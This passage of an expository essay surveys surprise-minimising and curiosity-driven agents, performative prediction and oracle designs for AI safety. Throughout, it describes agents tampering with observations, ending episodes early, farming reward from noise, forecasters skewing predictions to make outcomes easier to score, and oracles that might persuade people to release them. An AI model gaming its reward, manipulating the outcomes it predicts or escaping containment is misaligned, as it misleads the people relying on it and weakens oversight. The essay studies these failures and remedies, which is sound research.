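Friston answers that organisms minimise their average surprise given a model, $H(s \mid m)$, rather than the entropy of the sensory data alone, $H(s)$, which is lowest in a dark room. A thousand dark frames have zero entropy because they are identical, but under the robot's model of the lamp their total surprise is 2,000 bits, compared with about 415 for a thousand lit frames. Friston counts an organism's body and evolutionary history as part of its model, so on his account a dark room suits only creatures adapted to one, such as those that live in caves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* draws the same distinction and concludes that the dark-room problem was only a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

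Thornton doesn't accept that this settles the matter, because the answer now depends on where the model comes from. He imagines four robots built to film football matches. All of them minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently, and each now has a patch of pink pixels in the corner of its picture:

- One bases its probabilities on how light falls on solid objects. It moves about to get a sharper view of the patch and crashes into a barrier.
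- One uses the general statistics of images. It finds patches of colour normal and does nothing.
- One compares neighbouring pixels and expects texture everywhere. It wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, which is the least surprising thing it can look at.
- One understands football. It recognises a pink elephant standing on the pitch and flees.

The robot with the flag is observation-hacking, and the flag plays the same role as the dark room. Friston replies that only one possible model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that someone must first specify the robots' job and the period over which to average.

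Clark's objection is particularly important for artificial agents. Evolution removes animals that starve in the dark, however well they predict their hunger. A robot on mains power doesn't starve, so a designer who selected models purely for low average surprise might well end up with a robot that expects darkness and stays in it.

### Predictions that work as preferences

The robot must also keep expecting light while it is in the dark. Suppose it treats its initial model as 100 remembered frames, 25 of them dark, and adds each new frame to the count. After 50 frames in the cupboard, it expects light and dark equally. After 1,000, a dark frame has a surprise of only 0.1 bits, and opening the door would be more surprising than staying inside. An ordinary belief, which changes with evidence, would therefore only delay the problem. Solving it requires an expectation that evidence doesn't change.

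Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, consider the reply that hunger would soon drive anyone out of a dark room. They answer with the philosopher Colin Klein's argument that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, since it increases steadily until death, so an agent whose only goal is to predict has no reason to eat. They also ask why a thirsty agent that predicts it will drink should go and find water, when it could remove the error more easily by predicting that it won't drink.

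One solution is to make the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" impossible to revise, but people do revise it when the water is unsafe, during a religious fast, or on hunger strike. Adding an exception for each case turns the prediction into a description of whatever people do. Sun and Firestone compare this with a 1950s dispute over the psychologist B. F. Skinner's use of reinforcement to explain all behaviour. Where there was no visible reward, as when people talk to themselves, Skinner said they reinforced themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in saying that people leave dark rooms because they predict they will.

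In reply, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark accept in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that the predictions in question are biased. An animal in a famine continues to predict adequate blood sugar, and the resulting error makes it search for food. Whether an agent acts on a prediction or revises it depends on precision, the confidence the agent attaches to the prediction. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from other people, and a hunger striker's political commitments can temporarily outweigh the predictions about food. They acknowledge that there is no essential difference between goals and beliefs on this account. In their example, a child expects to be brilliant at mathematics. This expectation works at first as a goal, but if she keeps doing badly, it turns into an ordinary belief and she revises it.

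Sun and Firestone responded in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that "optimistic" already refers to desire. A prediction is optimistic only if the agent wants what it predicts, so a hermit's might be a day alone and somebody else's a feast with friends. They also argue that the theory gets pessimistic predictions wrong. It implies that if you expect to drink too much tonight, you should drink in order to be right, and friends you warned should encourage you. In fact, people bring less cash and ask their friends to watch them. Van de Cruys and colleagues could reply that a pessimistic prediction has too little precision to drive action, but they would then be using precision to explain what we ordinarily explain by desire.

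The mathematics supports Sun and Firestone on this point. Take any utility function $u(o)$ over observations and define a fixed "prediction"

$$p(o) = \frac{2^{u(o)}}{Z}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad -\log_2 p(o) = \log_2 Z - u(o),$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on what happens, an agent that minimises its average surprise against $p$ does exactly what an agent that maximises $u$ would do. Suppose designers value a charged battery at 3 and a flat one at 0. The corresponding prediction gives the charged battery a probability of 8/9 and the flat one 1/9. Their surprises are 0.17 and 3.17 bits, again 3 apart.

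An unrevisable prediction about observations is therefore equivalent to a preference. Berseth, Geng and colleagues compare their own method with active inference, Friston's account of action, and write that many active-inference designs encode the task's reward as a fixed prior. This is a serious concession for a theory meant to explain desire by prediction alone. Designers can use such priors without harm, but they have to supply the preferences themselves.

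Measuring surprise against fixed expectations makes the cupboard less attractive, but it also brings back the delusion box. The robot's expectation is about what it observes, so it can meet the expectation by jamming the battery gauge at "full", at least until the battery runs down. The robot is then much like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which had a strong incentive to forge its observations.

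### Expected free energy

Fixed preferences explain why an agent leaves a room where it would starve, but not why it explores beyond its needs. Sun and Firestone illustrate this with a "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with an intravenous drip and a thermostat, where every bodily prediction comes true but where they doubt anyone would stay.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, answer that agents minimise free energy over a long future, and that an agent has to know the world to avoid surprises later. The quantity for planning ahead is expected free energy. It has several versions, which all consist of an instrumental part and an epistemic part. One common form is

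$$G(a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p^*(o)\big]}_{\text{preference}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(q(s \mid o) \,\|\, q(s))\big]}_{\text{information gain}},$$

where $p^*$ contains the fixed expectations and both averages are over the observations that the agent forecasts if it takes action $a$. The agent chooses the action with the lowest $G$. Information gain has a minus sign, so observations that should change the agent's beliefs make an action more attractive.

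Suppose the robot's battery is flat, and it thinks there is an even chance that the next room has a working socket. If it goes to look, it will find out for certain, which gives it 1 bit of information. With the battery preferences from above, the options compare as follows, in bits:

| Option | Expected surprise | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the cupboard with a flat battery | 3.17 | 0 | 3.17 |
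| Search the next room | 1.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Stay in a cupboard that has a socket | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

The robot leaves the empty cupboard but stays in the one with a socket, which is its Homeostatic Room. It would leave that too if the expected information gain from searching exceeded 1.5 bits. Whether the dark room is attractive therefore depends on the size of the two terms, and the idea of avoiding surprise does not determine what the designer's preferences should be.

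Seth and colleagues stress that the information term follows from the mathematics and isn't an ad hoc addition. Whether it follows depends on which formula one extends into the future. Present free energy penalises the gap between the agent's belief and the evidence. Simply forecasting that penalty would discourage the agent from making observations that might change its mind. Expected free energy rewards a foreseen change of belief, so an agent that minimises it will sometimes choose the more surprising of two options. In practice, the design combines a reward for preferred observations with the information gain described in earlier sections, and it has the weaknesses of both.

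Supporters of the theory don't all credit the same term with solving the dark-room problem. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes active inference with preferences from active inference without them, and credits the preferences. It adds that a bat might be content in the dark. Seth and colleagues rely on information instead, but concede that their approach may not explain roller coasters or poetry in detail. They describe the free-energy principle as a framework for generating testable hypotheses rather than a testable hypothesis itself.

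Sun and Firestone remain unconvinced because Seth and colleagues don't specify the period over which people minimise expected free energy. A day, a lifetime and the history of the species would give different predictions. They also point to people who replay a favourite song, from which they learn almost nothing, and a terminally ill patient who takes a last exciting trip, which has no long-term predictive value. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, objects that an answer in the long run is useless when a lion is approaching. Correcting errors step by step takes time, so an agent without separate drives might leave its dark room too late.

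### Minimising surprise in turbulent games

While this dispute was going on, Berseth's group built an agent that has none of the built-in expectations Friston relies on. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward it only for reaching states that resemble those it has already visited in the current episode:

$$r(s_t) = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

The model $p_\theta$ is usually simple. In Tetris on a 4 × 10 board, it records how often each square has contained a block. If a square has been empty in nine of ten frames, the reward for that square is $\log_2 0.9$, or −0.15 bits, if it stays empty and −3.3 bits if it is filled. The model updates after each step, and the agent sees the model's current parameters when it chooses an action. The agent can therefore learn that a few surprising steps now may lead to a familiar situation later.

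Thornton said this kind of uninterpreted counting would lead to the dark room, but after 3,000 rounds of training the agent played Tetris almost perfectly, without losing. It did as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. It clears rows because a nearly empty board is more familiar to it than a full one. In two shooting games it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents that sought novelty did badly at all of these tasks. In Tetris they built ever more varied patterns of blocks, and in the cliff task the humanoid jumped off the edge.

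The explanation is that these worlds don't offer any peace to an agent that does nothing. Blocks keep falling and enemies keep shooting, so an agent has to work to keep its surroundings predictable. To measure this, Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of the states visited by a random player, by a novelty-seeking agent and by SMiRL. The gap in the last column adds the two agents' differences from the random player:

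| Game | Random | Novelty-seeking | SMiRL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 | −10.4 |
| Assault | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 206.5 | 208.4 | 196.3 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, random play is nearly as chaotic as deliberate novelty-seeking, and SMiRL makes a large difference. In Berzerk, random play is almost as calm as SMiRL's, so SMiRL has little disorder to prevent. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to play poorly in games like Berzerk, which include most of the Atari games they examined. They report entropies for these games but not scores, so their evidence that SMiRL fails in calm games is less direct than their evidence that it succeeds in chaotic ones.

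Their appendix describes something closer to a real dark room. In the shooting games, the agent learned to end each episode quickly, because a new episode returned it to a familiar opening scene. In Tetris it stacked the pieces into one tower, which also ended the game early with little variety. Berseth and colleagues then made the player invulnerable during training in the shooting games, and in Tetris they cleared the board after a loss without ending the episode. These changes forced the agent to learn to play. The humanoid needed less help on the cliff and the pedestal, where it learned to avoid falls even in episodes of fixed length.

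The agent looked for the easiest route to familiar observations, and it learned useful skills once its designers had closed that route. The agent could not tamper with its own sensors in any of these environments. Berseth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a drawing of a robot that builds a shelter to escape the changing weather, but a robot could get the same stable view with much less work by closing a curtain.

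SMiRL also shows how predictions can act as preferences in practice. Berseth and colleagues left the agent's reward function unchanged but filled its memory with pictures of a Tetris board in a box or checkerboard pattern. The agent then treated that pattern as normal and arranged its blocks towards it.

### A television in the maze

Agents that seek surprise have a longer experimental history. In 1991 Schmidhuber had replaced prediction error with improvement because error rewards noise, but error is much easier to calculate, and researchers returned to it when they began to train large neural networks. Pathak and colleagues published an influential version in 2017. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested it in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The reward is

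$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big),$$

the surprise of the next observation $x_{t+1}$ given the current one and the agent's action. The function $\phi$ reduces the picture to a smaller set of features, so that the agent doesn't earn reward for every flickering pixel. Pathak's group chose features that help a network work out which action the agent took between two frames. Leaves moving in the wind reveal nothing about the action, so the features should leave them out.

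Agents with these features beat a random player in 75% of the Atari games without seeing the score. A version with features from an untrained random network did so in 70%. With more parallel training, the random-feature agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because designers arrange games so that curiosity leads to progress. A player who dies goes back to the beginning. The curious agents had already seen the beginning many times, so they learned to stay alive, whereas SMiRL's agents had tried to die because the beginning was familiar.

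The games contained nothing that trapped the agents, so Burda and colleagues built a test in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

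This slowed learning drastically for both types of feature, although with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no summary figures. Like the coin flips in the first section, a random channel stays surprising, while a corridor offers almost no surprise once the agent knows it. The agents that eventually reached the goal had an external reward to draw them away, which an agent rewarded only for curiosity would lack.

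Burda and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm, an inadequate model, or a camera that shows only part of the scene would cause the same problem as a truly random source.

### Noise that the agent makes itself

Burda and colleagues warn that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress. To do this, it needs something outside the model that turns a known action into an unpredictable observation, such as a remote control, a pair of dice or a shelf of breakable objects. Choosing its actions at random isn't enough, because the model receives the chosen action and predicts what follows from it.

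Pathak's features gave less protection against the television than one might hope because they leave out only things that have no connection with the agent's actions. If the picture changes whenever the agent presses a button, the change is clear evidence of the press, so a network trained to identify the action can do better by representing the screen. Burda and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits their results and the definition of the features.

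In a more accidental case, Burda and colleagues let curious agents control both paddles in Pong, and the agents learned to play longer and longer rallies. Eventually the rallies exceeded a limit in the emulator, which began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions. Ordinary curious play had led the agents to a source of random images that nobody had deliberately added, though there is no sign that they were aiming for it.

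One remedy is to define novelty by how many steps it takes to reach an observation. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) stores observations from the current episode in a memory and rewards the agent only for observations that would take more than a few steps to reach from any of them. A trained network estimates this distance. Changing the channel takes one step, so a new channel should count as nearby however different the picture is, while a new room at the end of a long corridor counts as far away.

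An agent that can build things might exploit this way of judging novelty by effort. Going by the definition, if the limit is five steps and a hypothetical machine needs ten button presses to produce each new random picture, each picture would count as a distant place. The remedy suits a television that responds immediately, but it is less clear how it would handle noise that the agent had designed to be hard to reach.

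Another remedy keeps prediction error as the reward but subtracts the part that comes from irreducible noise. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the agent predicts both what it will see and how large its error will be. If the squared error on static averages 4 and the agent has learned to expect 4, the average reward for watching static is zero. The test used small grid mazes in which one action, "done", filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. Without this noise, the new agent and an ordinary error-seeking agent explored about equally well, and both visited more of the maze than an agent with no curiosity reward. Adding the noise made the ordinary agent visit far fewer places but barely affected the new agent.

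The subtraction works only once the agent has learned how noisy a source is. Until then, every unfamiliar source would earn it some reward, so an agent that could keep building new kinds of noise machine might keep earning reward. A similar question is whether an agent rewarded for information gain could keep earning reward from random digits on a disk. In 2026, researchers returned to the question of how much reward an agent can get from noise. The agents in these older experiments were small and learned one game or maze at a time, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the incentive comes from the reward formula, and a more capable agent would be better at finding or building noisy sources.

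Combining a reward for familiarity with one for novelty can help with some tasks. Berseth and colleagues tested this in a maze where enemies chase the agent but can't enter a safe room at the far end. With SMiRL's familiarity reward alone, the agent didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for visiting new locations, it learned to accept more surprise at first while searching for the doors, and then to settle in the safe room. The two rewards don't cancel out because novelty depends on everything the agent has done in training, whereas SMiRL's familiarity depends only on the current episode.

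The bonus counted locations in the maze, so a television would have earned the agent no bonus after its first visit to that spot. The bonus could count locations because the maze software reported the agent's position. A robot that had to recognise new places from camera frames alone might count every frame of static as a new place.

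## Predictors whose forecasts change the outcome (2017–2025)

A system that can only make predictions can still influence its own score if people act on them. If it forecasts a petrol shortage, drivers hurry to fill their tanks and help to cause one. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They say that policy-makers had long known about this effect but that machine learning researchers had neglected it. Developers noticed only that their data kept drifting, so they retrained their models.

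A performative forecast can be self-confirming, like the petrol forecast, or self-defeating, like a collision warning that makes the driver brake. The self-confirming kind matters most here because a predictor can use it to raise its score without knowing more about the world.

### Why the best-scoring forecast can be wrong

Suppose a system announces a probability $p$ that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Because drivers react to the announcement, the true chance is then

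$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

The only accurate forecast is 0.5, since announcing it makes the chance exactly 0.5. The developers use the log score, which is the log loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, the expected scores are:

| Announced probability | True chance afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.679 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | −0.665 |
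| 0.95 | 0.77 | −0.729 |

A forecast of about 0.84 scores best, even though it is wrong by 14 percentage points. If the chance stayed at 0.5 whatever the system announced, a forecast of 0.84 would score about −1.00, much worse than an honest forecast of 0.5.

The expected score has two parts, the uncertainty of the outcome and a penalty for misjudging it. Announcing 0.84 makes a shortage likely enough that the uncertainty falls from 0.693 to 0.607. The penalty for the wrong forecast is 0.058, so the system still gains 0.028. It has made the weekend easier to predict, much as the robot made the empty room easier to predict by locking its door.

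A forecast of 0.16 lowers the chance of a petrol shortage to 0.30 but scores exactly as well as a forecast of 0.84, so the system has no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a shortage less likely. The scoring also discourages the honest forecast, which scores worse than every other forecast between about 0.08 and 0.92.

### What a better scoring rule can do

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe. The log score is proper only under the assumption that the forecaster can't influence the predicted event. This assumption often goes unstated, but *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy stating it explicitly in 1956.

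Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after the announcement, as 0.5 does in the petrol example. They show that, for every strictly proper rule, some situations have a single fixed point but another forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

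This happens because a tiny departure from an accurate forecast barely reduces accuracy, while the gain from influencing the outcome is usually larger. The petrol example is unusual because its accurate forecast is exactly 0.5, where a tiny step in either direction gains nothing. The accurate forecast there stops being the best only when the slope of $f$ exceeds 0.5. Away from 0.5, much weaker influence is enough. For example, if the accurate forecast is 0.8 and the slope is only 0.2, the best forecast under the quadratic score, another common proper rule, is 0.9, which makes the true chance 0.82.

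To see how large such errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and calculated the best-scoring forecast in each. In the 948 worlds where the calculation finished in time, the forecast was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point. Nobody has measured whether real audiences respond like these random worlds, so the results show only that large errors can occur without a contrived example.

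For questions with two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close to the truth as desired. However, the reward for accuracy under such a rule varies enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and that no proper rule can give the guarantee for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had also found that proper rules reward manipulation when there are two outcomes. Chan added audits to the model and constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive.

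Even a perfectly honest forecaster may have a choice between outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. A scoring rule that rewards near-honesty still favours 10% or 90%, because the outcome is then easier to predict. The AI's choice between accurate forecasts therefore determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

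### Which kinds of training reward influence

A system doesn't automatically learn to announce 0.84 because that forecast scores best. The effect of a small change in the forecast on the expected log score $S$ has two parts:

$$\frac{dS}{dp} = \underbrace{\frac{f(p)-p}{p(1-p)}}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{f'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{influence}}.$$

At a forecast of 0.7, the accuracy part is −0.38, which pushes the forecast down towards the truth. The influence part is +0.51, so the total is +0.13, which pushes the forecast up.

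Ordinary training on recorded outcomes uses only the accuracy part, comparing the forecast with the outcome and taking the outcome as given. Suppose the developers retrain the petrol model after each weekend on the outcomes that its last forecast produced, with enough data to measure the true chance. A model that starts at 0.84 moves to 0.70, 0.62 and 0.57, and eventually settles at 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because the model there is the best fit to the data it generates.

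*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to a large class of algorithms that learn continuously. Such an algorithm converges to stability if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the loss it could have avoided by using the best single model throughout. Retraining can overshoot when forecasts strongly affect the outcome, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a slower version of retraining to prevent large jumps.

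*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable points can settle on the model with the highest loss, and argues that developers should therefore look beyond stability. That advice suits developers who want low loss, but the same result is reassuring to someone who wants honest forecasts. For example, retraining leads the petrol model to 0.5 even though the forecasts on either side score better.

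Stability also does not determine which accurate forecast the system reaches. In the bank example, repeated retraining from 50% ends at 10%, and from 70% it ends at 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than optimising the choice of forecast, because the result depends on accidents such as the starting point rather than on a goal.

Reinforcement learning includes the influence part because it tries different forecasts and makes those that scored higher more likely, whatever the reason for their score. Keeping the best-scoring of several deployed versions has the same effect, and in the petrol example it would favour versions that announce about 0.84 or 0.16.

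A model trained only for accuracy might also develop an internal search for ways to achieve something. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Demski's informal story about a prediction machine, connects the problem of oracles with such "inner optimizers". A machine with an inner optimizer might choose a forecast for its effects even though its training never rewarded this. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (John_Maxwell, 2019) considers a machine whose picture of the world includes a Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions. Such a machine could model the consequences of published forecasts without treating them as consequences of its own choices. The scoring rule doesn't settle whether a trained predictor would stay like this, which is an empirical question about its internal workings.

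### Tests for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a change in the training method alone could make a learner start influencing its own data. They call an incentive hidden if influencing the data would improve the learner's performance but the learner does not act on the incentive. In two very simple tests, they added a second layer of learning called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.

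In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number won't vary on the next step. This false forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the first number's variance from the error on the next step. A learner that keeps making the false forecast can lower its average error if that variance is greater than 0.25.

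The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step, but a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners myopically, on the reward from the current step alone, so the learners should defect. Cooperation is a sign that an action's effect on later steps has influenced the training.

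The basic learners almost never exploited their influence in either test. With population-based training added, they often did, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The loss and reward were unchanged, but the selection step kept learners whose earlier behaviour had made their current task easier.

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without selection. They tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no population and no weight on future rewards. In 3 of 5 runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly compares the reward for repeated defection (−0.5) with the reward for repeated cooperation (0), so it can wrongly credit the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

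These results show that myopic training is not a reliable remedy, because developers can set the weight on future rewards to zero and still get a learner that invests in the future. Myopia also doesn't fix the petrol forecast, because the forecast influences the event it is scored on. A system that optimises only its next score would still gain by announcing 0.84. To prevent that, training has to treat the outcome as unaffected by the forecast, which is a different requirement from ignoring the future.

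Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that if a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the basic learners, although with 10 learners and replacement at every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases. The method requires several copies of the environment that don't affect one another, which is difficult to arrange when the environment consists of everyone who reads the news in a country.

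### Do recommender systems make people predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that recommender systems already influence the people whose behaviour they predict. A system that learns to maximise clicks can do so by learning what users like or by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. He suggests that people with extreme political views may be more predictable, in which case such a system would push users towards extremes.

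If a reader is equally likely to click on sport or politics, no system can predict the choice correctly more than half the time. If months of political headlines raise the reader's preference for politics to 90%, a system can be right nine times out of ten. It can also improve its accuracy by driving away undecided readers and keeping predictable ones.

Krueger and colleagues simulated both routes. At each step, a user of some type visits a news service, the recommender chooses an article type for the top position, and the user clicks something. Seeing a topic at the top increases that user type's interest in it. Users also become more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that predicts what the user will click.

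They ran 20 trials with population-based training, using 20 recommenders and a replacement every 10 steps, and 20 trials without it. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps the audience usually consisted of a single type. Population-based training increased these changes only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate recommenders caused less change with it than without it. Context swapping, which had worked in the simpler tests, didn't work well here.

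This simulation supports only part of Russell's claim. It shows that a training method can amplify influence on users when such influence exists, and that stronger predictors may be the first to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built this influence into the environment, so the experiment can't show that real users respond this way.

Most evidence about real people concerns individual steps of the mechanism. Krueger and colleagues cite an experiment in which exposure to a false news story made people rate it as more accurate, and presume interest in such stories would grow too. One of the largest field experiments, published by Guess and colleagues in 2023, replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation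 didn't change detectably.

That result counts against a large effect on political attitudes within three months. It provides little evidence about slower changes, and the experiment didn't measure whether the users' clicks became easier to predict. A direct test would have to follow the same people under different recommenders and check how well one fixed model predicts their choices over time. It would also have to separate changes in the people from improvements in the recommender's predictions as it collects more data about them. Without such a test, Russell's claim is a plausible account of what the training rewards, but there is little evidence about how much that training has changed anyone.

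### Oracles that predict an unread world

In AI safety, an oracle is a system restricted to answering questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle gives little protection if its goals conflict with those of its users, because its answers still reach people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore looked for designs that would be safe even if the oracle were arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it.

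Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. In all other cases, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. If $E$ stands for an erasure, the reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

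where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and $S(F,o)$ is a proper score for the answer $o$ to a question about the quantity $F$. An answer can't affect the outcome when nobody sees it, so the oracle does best by honestly predicting what would happen in a world without its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network of this kind to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was erased, the companies earned fixed profits from 0 to 25. When the public saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network's public forecast was 6, and the accurate public forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast.

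A forecast of company profits is less useful if it ignores its own effect, but people who ask for warnings may want a forecast that does so. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes people will act on the answers and so make them false. A counterfactual oracle can describe the accident that would happen if nobody received a warning.

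The method has other drawbacks. If erasures happen 1% of the time, the oracle gets feedback on only one question in a hundred. The automatic system must be able to judge the answer, so a question about a new medical treatment is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. People also mustn't put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first could predict a world influenced by the second one's answer. The oracle must also be unable to influence the scoring system. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning, so people always get an answer.

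The second design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to release it but doesn't prevent self-confirming forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for it are those where the oracle makes an unlikely event likely by naming it. They also warn against joining short answers into longer ones. If five-bit messages are safe, a question with 1,024 possible answers needs two of them, and two oracles might choose halves that are dangerous only when combined.

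### Choosing what a predictor should assume

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats existing language models as predictors of what text would appear in given circumstances. It proposes getting useful work from a model by choosing those circumstances, so the model would need no goal beyond prediction. For example, users could have it predict a report by a careful research team that had spent ten years on a problem.

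Hubinger and colleagues describe such a model as watching the world through cameras, which stand for whatever process collects its data. Users can specify what the cameras show but not what is in front of them. This becomes a problem when users specify something improbable. If the chance that a genuine cure for a disease appears in a medical archive next year is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that someone plants a convincing fake is 1 in 1,000, a model told that the archive announces a cure should be 91% sure that it's a fake and predict the rest of the text accordingly.

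A predictor that correctly forecasts what a camera would show after somebody else tampered with it is not observation-hacking, because it has done nothing to the camera itself. The most worrying case is a request for text so good that its most likely author is a powerful and possibly hostile AI, because a good predictor would then imitate that AI. Users can add conditions that make tampering less likely, such as an earlier date or a world where AI research has stopped, but each condition takes the model further from its training data. They can also ask for less impressive work, but the result is then less useful.

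### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without having goals in it. Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, founded the non-profit LawZero that June to build it. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) described a first use as a guardrail that would estimate whether another AI's planned action could cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

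*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and his colleagues published in July 2026, describes the later design in detail. The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Before training, a separate process labels each record either as an established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something that somebody said. For example, the claim that the Earth accelerates upwards would appear in the data only as something the Flat Earth Society said in its FAQ in 2025, and the predictor would have to estimate the probability that it is true.

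This partly answers the camera problem, because users could ask whether a cure exists instead of what an archive would show. But records of direct measurements still count as facts, so a tampered instrument could mislead the predictor. The design assumes that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect, and it tries to deal with occasional labelling errors through caution. It doesn't yet include a labelling algorithm, only a list of requirements for one.

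For performative forecasts, the design separates the prediction from the decision to publish it. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, but the predictor can still estimate those effects. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, looks for a value $q$ that satisfies

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

If the system publishes the probability $q$ for an event $y$ in circumstances $x$, the predictor $Q$ should still give $y$ the probability $q$. In the petrol example, this means $q = 0.2 + 0.6q$, so the system publishes 0.5.

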